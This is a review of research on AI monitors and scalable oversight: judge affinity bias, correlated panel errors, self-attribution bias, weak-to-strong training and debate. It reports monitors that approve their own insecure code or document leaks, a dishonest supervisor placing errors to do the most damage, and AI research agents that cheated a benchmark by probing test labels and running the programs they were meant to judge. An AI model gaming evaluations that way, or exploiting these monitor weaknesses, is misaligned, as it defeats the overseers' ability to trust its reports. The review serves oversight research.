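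Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge can show this bias without having such a preference. If the judge makes the same mistake as the worker, it will mark the worker's wrong answer as correct.

Kim and colleagues show how this works by using one model's answers as the key for grading others. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, a weaker model gets 60 right, and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer to 9 of those 15, the judge marks those 9 as correct, along with the 55 that both got right, so the weaker model scores 64 instead of 60.

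A stronger model that gets 90 questions right is instead scored too low. Suppose that it and the judge are both right on 78 questions and both wrong on 8, and that they give the same wrong answer to 5 of those 8. The judge gives it 83 points, 78 for the shared right answers and 5 for the shared wrong ones. It loses points on the 12 questions that it got right and the judge got wrong. The judge's scores therefore put the stronger model only 19 points ahead of the weaker one, when the true gap is 30.

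Kim and colleagues found that judges on HELM overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. An overseer weaker than the model it checks will therefore tend to report some of that model's correct answers as errors and pass the errors they share.

### Nine judges with two votes

A panel of judges is another way to seek independence. If nine judges made unrelated errors and each was right more often than not, a majority vote would be much more reliable than any one of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided, for instance, whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

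Kohli measured the panel's independence with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel carries as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Two other datasets of the same kind gave 2.35 and 2.48 votes, and a test of choosing the better of two AI responses gave 1.99.

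The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. A simulated panel of independent judges with the same error rates was right about 94% of the time. On the other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 points, but a company would need some labelled cases to find out which judge was best. Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy helped little because it added no new information.

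A reviewer would also be badly overconfident to treat a unanimous verdict as near-certain. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those 319. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Choosing judges from different families did not help much here either. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93 independent votes. Asking judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

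Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 on the same datasets, so human reviewers share errors too, though less than the models do. The results cover only tasks with a fixed set of answers, and the judges' errors might vary more on long transcripts.

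### Do monitors go easy on their own actions?

Models can also judge an action differently because they took it themselves. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on coding and on the use of tools such as email. Each model rated how correct or how risky an action was, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers compared ratings of the same action in three settings:

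- **Fresh context.** The action appeared in a new conversation, as part of the user's message.
- **Previous turn.** The action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
- **Same turn.** The model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

In the coding test, the researchers ran each piece of code to see whether it worked. The chance that GPT-5 rated a working solution above a failing one was 0.99 in a fresh context. This fell to 0.92 when it rated code from its previous turn and to 0.89 when it rated code from the same turn. Ratings rose most for code that failed, which is the code a monitor most needs to catch.

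Some effects were larger. In one setting, the researchers hid instructions in a program's comments that led models to write insecure code. Models were five times more likely to approve the code when the conversation presented it as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 after leaking them itself. Letting a model reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

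Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on its ratings. In a fresh context, average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model, or nobody as the author. If the bias came from models favoring code they took to be their own, this information should have mattered more.

Khullar and colleagues think that producing an action acts as a commitment that affects the model's later judgement, much as people defend choices they have already made. Telling a model that it wrote something does not recreate that commitment. Placing code in one of the model's earlier replies was often not enough either, because the bias was much weaker when another model had written the code. The researchers suggest that models recognise their own answers, but have not identified how.

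As a result, an ordinary test can miss the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, it scored 0.99 at separating good code from bad in all three settings. A company that tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples and then has it review its own work could expect 0.99 and get 0.89. However, the bias did appear with prewritten actions in some other tests, including one about scam emails and malware warnings.

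The remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This takes more computation than a follow-up question because the model has to process the material again, but it also helps diagnose failures. If a monitor approves its own dangerous actions in the original conversation but flags them in a new one, the fault may lie in how the company runs it rather than in a dishonest attempt to cover for itself.

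### Favouring familiar answers

Even with a fresh context, a judge may favour answers like those it would write, which is known as self-preference. This is hard to measure because when a judge ranks its own answer first, that answer may be the best one.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each model ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced the average bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of the questions. As in the study by Khullar and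 colleagues, stated authorship was not the main cause.

The choice of measure can change which judge looks biased. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers first overall, and its bias was only 0.97 places. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did but ranked them 2.22 places higher, evidently because it marked other models' answers even more harshly. A company that rates judges for favouritism therefore needs to decide whether to use their marks or their rankings.

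In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a smaller bias towards a judge's own family. Judges from four families compared answers in pairs, and none judged its own answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, while Yi's won 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, so both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Measuring how much more a judge supports its own family than other families made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, but that measure mostly tracked which family wrote the best answers.

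Familiarity may explain much of this bias. Each word or word fragment of text from a judge's own model family was, on average, about twice as predictable to that judge. When Awuni and colleagues allowed for this, the effect of family shrank by 61%, though that does not prove that familiarity causes the bias. The order of the answers was a bigger problem, since swapping it changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. A company should therefore deal with order before family.

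Some AI judges do not favour models from their own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one Qwen judge preferred its own family's feedback 2.78 percentage points less often than other judges did. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found no favouritism in a control experiment where a small Qwen model wrote short descriptions of conversations and judges had to pick the true description from among altered versions. When judges read the conversation itself, a larger Qwen model scored 0.988 out of 1 and a DeepSeek model scored 0.999. When they read only another model's account of the conversation's internal traces, they scored 0.605 and 0.615. The small Qwen model also gained no advantage as a judge.

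This result is weaker evidence against self-preference than it seems, because the small Qwen model had also written the altered versions, so a judge that favored Qwen's style would have favored all the candidates. The experiment does show that judges from the writer's model family were no better than other judges at telling true descriptions from false ones.

The kind of question probably also affects how independent an overseer is. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged whether AI reviewers had spotted errors planted in scientific papers. All three agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 cases, which left little room for any to favour its own model family. It is easy to check whether a review mentions a particular error, whereas the best answer to a doctor's question is partly a matter of taste. Goel and colleagues' judges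 also answered a yes-or-no question, but without an answer key, so shared false beliefs could still affect their verdicts.

A company can test its monitors for favouritism by giving several of them the same transcript and comparing their verdicts, as Ansari and colleagues did with medical answers. This will show which monitor is unusually lenient towards a particular worker, but not which monitor is right. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers in that study, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers higher than the rest of the panel did.

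## What makes a weak supervisor useful to a stronger model?

A model that gets its training signal from a judge can learn to repeat the judge's mistakes. If it doesn't learn them, they do little harm. A judge's usefulness for training therefore depends partly on the model being trained.

This matters most when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, but nobody can run that experiment yet. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisors.

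### The first experiments

The method had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a small model on a task with correct labels, then had it label new examples. This was the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. Its accuracy was the ceiling.

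A student that merely copied its supervisor would be no more accurate than the supervisor. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from there to the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that classified 56.6% of photographs correctly. A student trained on its labels reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, so it gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of 58%. A stronger student reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so it gained only 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 42%. The stronger student classified more photographs correctly but fell further short of its ceiling.

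The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. In chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. In predicting preferences, they usually recovered about 10%. Predicting preferences is the closest of these tasks to what a judge does in practice, because developers train chatbots on such predictions.

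Burns and colleagues improved some of these figures by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, this method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

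One explanation is that the stronger model already has most of the information it needs. A large model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether a piece of code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels only have to show which question the model should answer.

The student must also avoid copying the supervisor's mistakes, which is easier when they are random than when they follow a pattern. Suppose a supervisor gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If the mistakes are random, the student sees the correct label four times out of five on every kind of question, and it can be right every time by learning the more common label. If the supervisor instead gets every long question wrong, and these make up the 20%, the student can learn that pattern and get them wrong too.

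Burns and colleagues trained stronger models on artificial labels that had equal error rates but different patterns of error. The models became much more accurate than the labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on them when the supervisor was built so that the models could reproduce its answers exactly.

With real supervisors, the results fell between these extremes. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes, though larger students copied fewer. On the preference task, students much larger than their supervisors often became more accurate at first, then less accurate before the first pass through the training data ended, because they began to fit the supervisors' errors. With unlimited data, ordinary training should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

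These experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be when people are the supervisors, for two reasons. Large models have read an enormous amount of human writing, so they may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's. They have also read human-level answers to many of the test tasks, and that knowledge could be easier to bring out than knowledge no person has. The photograph experiment avoids the second problem because the students had never seen labelled images before, and they still recovered about half the gap.

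### The misfit result

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how much a student should improve on its supervisor. They studied tasks where the answer is a number and measured error as the average squared difference from the truth. After training, the student's answers still differ from the labels it learned from, and the average squared difference between them is the misfit. Their theorem states that

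student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least the amount it fails to copy.

In the proof, each possible set of answers is a point, and the error between two sets is the squared distance between their points. The answers the student can learn form a flat surface. Training moves the student to the point on that surface nearest to the supervisor's labels, so the line from the student to the supervisor meets the surface at a right angle. If the truth also lies on the surface, then the truth, the student and the supervisor form a right-angled triangle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the supervisor's error equals the student's error plus the misfit, which is the error between the student and the supervisor. For example, a supervisor with an error of 5 and a misfit of 4 produces a student with an error of 1.

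The surface doesn't have to be flat, as long as the set of learnable answers is convex, meaning any average of two learnable answers is also learnable. The angle can then be wider than a right angle, which is why the theorem has an inequality. The theorem also assumes that the student could in principle learn the truth and has unlimited labels. A second theorem relaxes both assumptions but adds some extra error. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the improvement closely matched the misfit.

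A less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better teacher. If Supervisor J has an error of 5 and a misfit of 4, its student's error is at most 1. If Supervisor K has an error of 2 and a misfit of 0.5, its student's error is at most 1.5. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest. To do this, a company has to train a student on each supervisor's labels and use some correct labels to measure each supervisor's true error.

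### Tests on real language models

Predicting a good match before training would take less compute than training every pair to find out. Goel and colleagues tested whether they could do this with a measure they had developed of how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. They paired four weak supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks, for a total of 180 training runs. The table gives average accuracy.

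| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The supervisors started out ahead because they had already trained on the tasks. These averages imply a PGR of about 46%, close to what the OpenAI team found with GPT-4.

Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this came from differences in accuracy, since a student has more to learn from a supervisor that is much more accurate. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. That is enough to help choose between supervisors of similar accuracy, but too little to replace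 testing them.

They also found that weak supervisors teach students new things as well as bringing out what they already know. On questions that the supervisor got right and a student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time. A few of these successes may be luck, since two training runs can differ on borderline questions. On questions where the supervisor was wrong and the student trained on correct labels was right, the student with weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. If a student could combine everything that either source got right, its accuracy would reach 89.2%, so training on correct labels does not set an upper limit.

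*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, with one supervisor and several students. OLMo2-1B, a small open model, labelled multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, and three models from the same family learned from a random selection of its labels.

| Student | Before training | With weak labels | With correct labels | Share of improvement recovered |
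|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1% | 49.0% | 49.6% | 91% |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 48% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 12% |

The last column differs from PGR because it measures improvement from the student's own starting point. OLMo2-1B's labels helped the smallest student almost as much as correct labels did, but they helped the largest very little. Another supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, gave its five students between 71% and 87% of the possible improvement, with no such decline for larger models. A single rating of OLMo2-1B as a teacher could not describe all three of its results.

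### How a student divides up its supervisor's error

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains mathematically why accuracy alone is not enough to rank supervisors. It divides each supervisor's error into a part that the student absorbs and a part that the student filters out.

A student model might learn to score transcripts for risk using a fixed list of features that includes the transcript's length but not the time of day when the supervisor read it. If the supervisor scores long transcripts too high, the student will learn to do the same. But if the supervisor is too strict in the morning and too lenient in the afternoon, the student has no feature that would let it reproduce the pattern, so those errors average out.

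In symbols, let *e* be the supervisor's error, *Pe* the part that the student absorbs and *Qe* the part that it filters out. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared sizes add up:

supervisor's error = ‖*Pe*‖² + ‖*Qe*‖²

student's error = *A* + ‖*Pe*‖².

The term *A* is the error the student would make even with perfect labels, because its features cannot fully represent the truth. Subtracting one line from the other shows that the student improves on its supervisor by ‖*Qe*‖² − *A*. When *A* is zero, this is the misfit result.

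Li and Cai give an example of two situations in which the supervisors have the same average error.

| | Large error filtered out | Large error absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' error | 5 | 5 |
| Part absorbed | 1 | 4 |
| Part filtered out | 4 | 1 |
| Student's error with perfect labels (*A*) | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error with weak labels | 3 | 6 |
| Improvement on the supervisors | 2 | −1 |

Training on the labels helps in one situation and does harm in the other.

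More detailed records of the supervisors' errors do not solve this. Li and Cai prove that even someone who knows the size of every supervisor's error, and exactly how those errors overlap, may be unable to predict the student's error. In this example, it could be anywhere from 2, if the student filtered everything out, to 7, if it absorbed everything. Correlations between supervisors' errors matter a great deal for a panel of judges, but they don't measure how those errors relate to the student.

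The same problem affects how much weight to give each supervisor when a student learns from a mixture of their labels. A standard rule for combining forecasts with unrelated errors weights each source by one divided by its error. Take two invented supervisors whose errors are unrelated to each other:

| | Supervisor L | Supervisor M |
|---|---|---|
| Part absorbed | 1 | 0.1 |
| Part filtered out | 1 | 7.9 |
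| Total error | 2 | 8 |
| Weight by total error | 80% | 20% |
| Weight by absorbed error | 9% | 91% |

Weighting by total error adds 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 0.1 = 0.644 to the student's error. Weighting by absorbed error adds only 0.091, about a seventh as much. The standard rule gives Supervisor M little weight because of errors that the student would never have absorbed. Li and Cai prove that the ratio of the first added error to the second can be arbitrarily large.

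### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the choice

Li and Cai prove that a company can't always find out which errors its student absorbs by training it on each supervisor's labels and comparing the results, no matter how much unlabelled data the company has.

The proof uses an example in which each case has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, and each feature is +1 or −1 at random. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. Supervisor 1 gives each case the label 2*u* + *z* + *v*, from which the student learns 2*u* + *z*. Supervisor 2 gives the label −2*u* + *z* − *v*, from which the student learns −2*u* + *z*. The company can observe all of this, but it does not know whether the correct answer is ½*u* + *v* or the opposite, −½*u* − *v*.

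| Correct answer | Error of Supervisor 1 | Error of its student | Error of Supervisor 2 | Error of its student | Best weight on Supervisor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½*u* + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 62.5% |
| −½*u* − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 37.5% |

If the correct answer is ½*u* + *v*, for instance, Supervisor 1's error is 1.5*u* + *z*, which has an average square of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The company should prefer Supervisor 1 in one case and Supervisor 2 in the other, but it sees the same information in both, so its safest choice is to weight the supervisors equally.

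The table also shows that how much a student improves on its supervisor is a poor guide to which supervisor is better. The less accurate supervisor's student improves on it by 3, while the more accurate supervisor's student does worse than it by 1, but the second student still makes about half as much error as the first. PGR can mislead in the same way. Suppose a student's ceiling is 90%. A supervisor with 80% accuracy that produces a student with 84% has a PGR of 40%. A supervisor with 60% accuracy that produces a student with 78% has a PGR of 60%, but no company should choose it over the first, because its student is less accurate.

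### How a few correct labels help

In this example, one correct label would be enough, because the two possible answers have opposite signs in every case. Real tasks have many more possible answers, but the company still only has to learn how the truth lines up with the differences between its candidate students. With *m* supervisors, there are at most *m* − 1 independent differences, however large the student is.

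Li and Cai show how much error remains when a company estimates these quantities from *n* correct labels. If the average squared size of a label is at most *s*², the student's expected error exceeds that of the best possible mixture by no more than

*s*² × (*m* − 1) / *n*.

With five supervisors, an *s*² of 1 and 100 correct labels, this comes to 0.04. With 400 labels, it falls to 0.01. Companies may need even fewer labels if they know the exact rule each supervisor used to learn, but this is unrealistic for language models.

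Weak supervisors are useful when there are too few correct labels for a task that complex, and some mixture of the supervisors gets most of the answers right. A company with enough correct labels could train the stronger model on them directly.

These proofs assume squared error and a linear learner, so training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the two resulting students. This property holds when developers freeze a model and train only a final linear layer with fixed settings, but not for ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the whole network. The experiments also use only simulated data. In one set of simulated supervisors, accuracy and value to the student had a rank correlation of 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions, and 0.34 when they followed a pattern. Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors' errors follow such a pattern.

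### How far accuracy gets in practice

Some successful methods for real models do rely on accuracy. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) combined several weak language models and gave each a weight based on its errors on labelled examples. This improved the student by up to 3.2% on questions like those in training. The weights may not account for all of the improvement, because the method also trains each new supervisor on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, which makes their errors differ.

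Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, adjusted each supervisor's weight during the student's training instead of setting it in advance. The more accurate supervisors ended up with higher weights, which suggests that accuracy is often a fair guide to a supervisor's value, though not a guaranteed one. The method beat the alternatives by over 30% when the data differed from what the supervisors had trained on. Under those conditions, ordinary weak-to-strong training often left the student performing worse than its supervisors, so a supervisor's good results on familiar data may not carry over to new data.

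Another approach is to rate each label instead of each supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network to read the supervisor's internal activity as it finishes an answer and estimate the probability that the answer is correct. They call this estimate a trust score, and the student learns only from the labels with the highest scores. The network needs some correct labels, but they can come from a different set of questions of the same type.

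On general knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter student recovered 96% of the possible improvement when trained on the trusted labels, compared with 12% when trained on randomly chosen ones. In five of eight combinations of supervisor and student, the results were statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels. They were better in one and worse in two. The method even worked in mathematics with a supervisor that solved fewer than 5% of the test problems. A single overall score would have ruled that supervisor out, although some of its labels were good enough to train the student.

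The trust scores became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved them to a different type of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. A company would therefore need a separate network for each type of task, much as a trust profile has a separate rating for each domain.

### AI researchers work on the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had greatly improved weak-to-strong training in a small test. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to teach one with 4 billion to judge which of two chat responses is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

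Several of the agents' methods used the student to assess the supervisor's labels case by case. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that separated better responses from worse ones, and gave more weight to labels that matched that pattern. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how the supervisor's error rate varied from case to case and corrected labels that conflicted with the student's judgement.

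The score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method works. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on the test. Some also cheated. One changed its answer to a single test question and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

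Tests on other tasks are better evidence. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the human researchers' best result on code. The second method Anthropic tried reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's own untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code. The weak labels were no longer useful because the student was less able to use them.

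The improvement also disappeared at production scale. When Wen and colleagues used one of the methods to train Claude Sonnet 4, performance rose by half a point, which was within the margin of error. They think the model's preferences, as they had measured them, were too weak to correct the labels. According to the announcement, this was the most effective method, but according to the technical report, it was the one with a PGR of 0.78. If the technical report is right, nobody has shown whether the 0.97 method works at scale.

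### One number for each pair

How well a supervisor teaches depends on the student, the task and the training method. This counts against a single trust score, which would have to be the same for every student, but a trust profile is not necessarily the answer either. A company choosing a supervisor for a particular student needs only one number for each candidate, the resulting student's error on correctly labelled cases. Like false agreement between a worker and its monitor, this number describes a pair of models, and no general description of the supervisor can replace it.

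Getting that number for every pairing of five supervisors and four students on three tasks would take 60 training runs, plus correct labels for each task. A profile can help narrow the list of supervisors first. Accuracy on the task is a reasonable place to start, and if supervisors are similarly accurate, the company can choose those whose mistakes overlap least with the student's. It can then train students with the few supervisors that remain and compare the students.

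How well a supervisor teaches is also a poor guide to how well it monitors. If a model gets a random 20% of cases wrong, a student trained on its labels can filter out those errors and become far more accurate than its teacher. If the same model monitors transcripts, nothing filters out its errors, and it will miss one attack in five. A company that uses one model in both roles needs to rate it separately for each.

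Almost all of these experiments used honest supervisors that gave wrong labels because they lacked the ability to give right ones. A dishonest supervisor could choose its errors to do the most damage. Burns and colleagues came closest to testing this by creating labels that were wrong exactly where the student would otherwise have been most confidently right. These labels had the same error rate as several other artificial sets, but the results varied greatly between the sets.

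Li and Cai's formulas apply to deliberate errors as well as accidental ones, so they can describe the worst case. In the example where the supervisors' error was 5, a supervisor that knew which features the student used could put all of its error where the student would absorb it, raising the student's error to 7. It would be as accurate as the harmless supervisor whose student had an error of 2.

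## What makes a good judge of a debate between AI models?

A weak supervisor that labels answers on its own can use only what it already knows. In a debate, two stronger models help it by arguing for opposing answers to a question. The supervisor, which may be a person or a weaker model, acts as judge, reading the arguments and picking a side. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that models trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth.

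Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one model. That model argues for its own answer or for one the researchers assigned. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the consultancy judge.

In both formats, the judge reads text that a model wrote to persuade it, so a good judge may need more than knowledge of the subject.

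### Early results

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the stories, and a program marked which quotes were genuine.

| | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
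| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Persuasive lies seem to do less harm when an equally persuasive opponent can answer them.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and questions about images. The judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine. But they did clearly better with debate than when answering alone only on tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On the other tasks, debate helped a little or not at all.

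Kenton and colleagues also warned that consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researcher Julian Michael said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in one early experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that believes the consultant that often, whether or not the consultant is right, will score 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, the same as guessing.

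*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing debate with consultancy. One problem is that accuracy in consultancy depends on how often the consultant tells the truth. Suppose a judge believes a truthful consultant 80% of the time and a lying one 60% of the time. The judge is right 60% of the time if half the consultants lie, and 76% if only a tenth do. The paper proposes measuring how far a format favours truth over falsehood, by subtracting the logarithm of the judge's belief in the lying consultant from that of its belief in the truthful one. Here that gives ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.29, however many consultants lie.

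### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal investigated when debate works. No model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. In debates, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. Consultancy worked the same way but without the critic.

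The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 score for correct solutions and the F1 score for incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything scores poorly on this measure. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100, it is right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41, the average of 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones.

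The table shows how many problems each model solved on its own and how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debaters solved | Judge solved | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
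| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

Only the first three gains were statistically significant. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the safer estimate.

Where debate helped, judges approved about 7 to 10 fewer of every 100 wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Elasky and colleagues consider approving wrong solutions the more important error to prevent in training. It reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right solution only withholds a reward.

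They think debate helps under two conditions:

- **The critic is better than the judge at classifying solutions.** In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic's macro-F1 was either slightly below that of the judge working without a critic or only 0.7 points above it.
- **The judge checks what the critic says.** A judge that does this might run the critic's counterexample through the code. Other judges treat the critic as a witness, summarise what each side said and pick one.

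Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had worked through the problem for itself.

| Judge | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | Yes |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | No |

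The judge gpt-oss-20B could check solutions and usually did when it was given only the proposer's side. It mostly stopped checking when a critic was added. A company that measures how often a judge checks solutions in one format therefore cannot assume the result will hold in another.

A judge's own skill at the task did not predict whether debate would help. Gemini 3 Flash solved an eighth of its puzzles and gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved more than half of its programming problems and gained almost nothing. A company that picked judges by their benchmark scores would not have known which ones debate would help.

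But the puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, so solve rates on the two are not comparable. Among the three judges of code, the one that gained was also the best programmer. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps judges above a certain threshold of ability. Ability may therefore be necessary for a judge to benefit from debate, but not sufficient.

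Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. A measure unrelated to the results would still rank the three successful pairings above the other two one time in ten, and comparing several measures made such a chance match more likely. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so we cannot tell from the data whether one matters more.

Further rounds of argument did not measurably change the verdicts. The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain, so a company could get the same benefit more cheaply from a single independent critique. In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a reader objected that the format was a grader with extra help rather than a debate. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how judges cope with a critic that tries to mislead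 them.

### Checking the wrong claim

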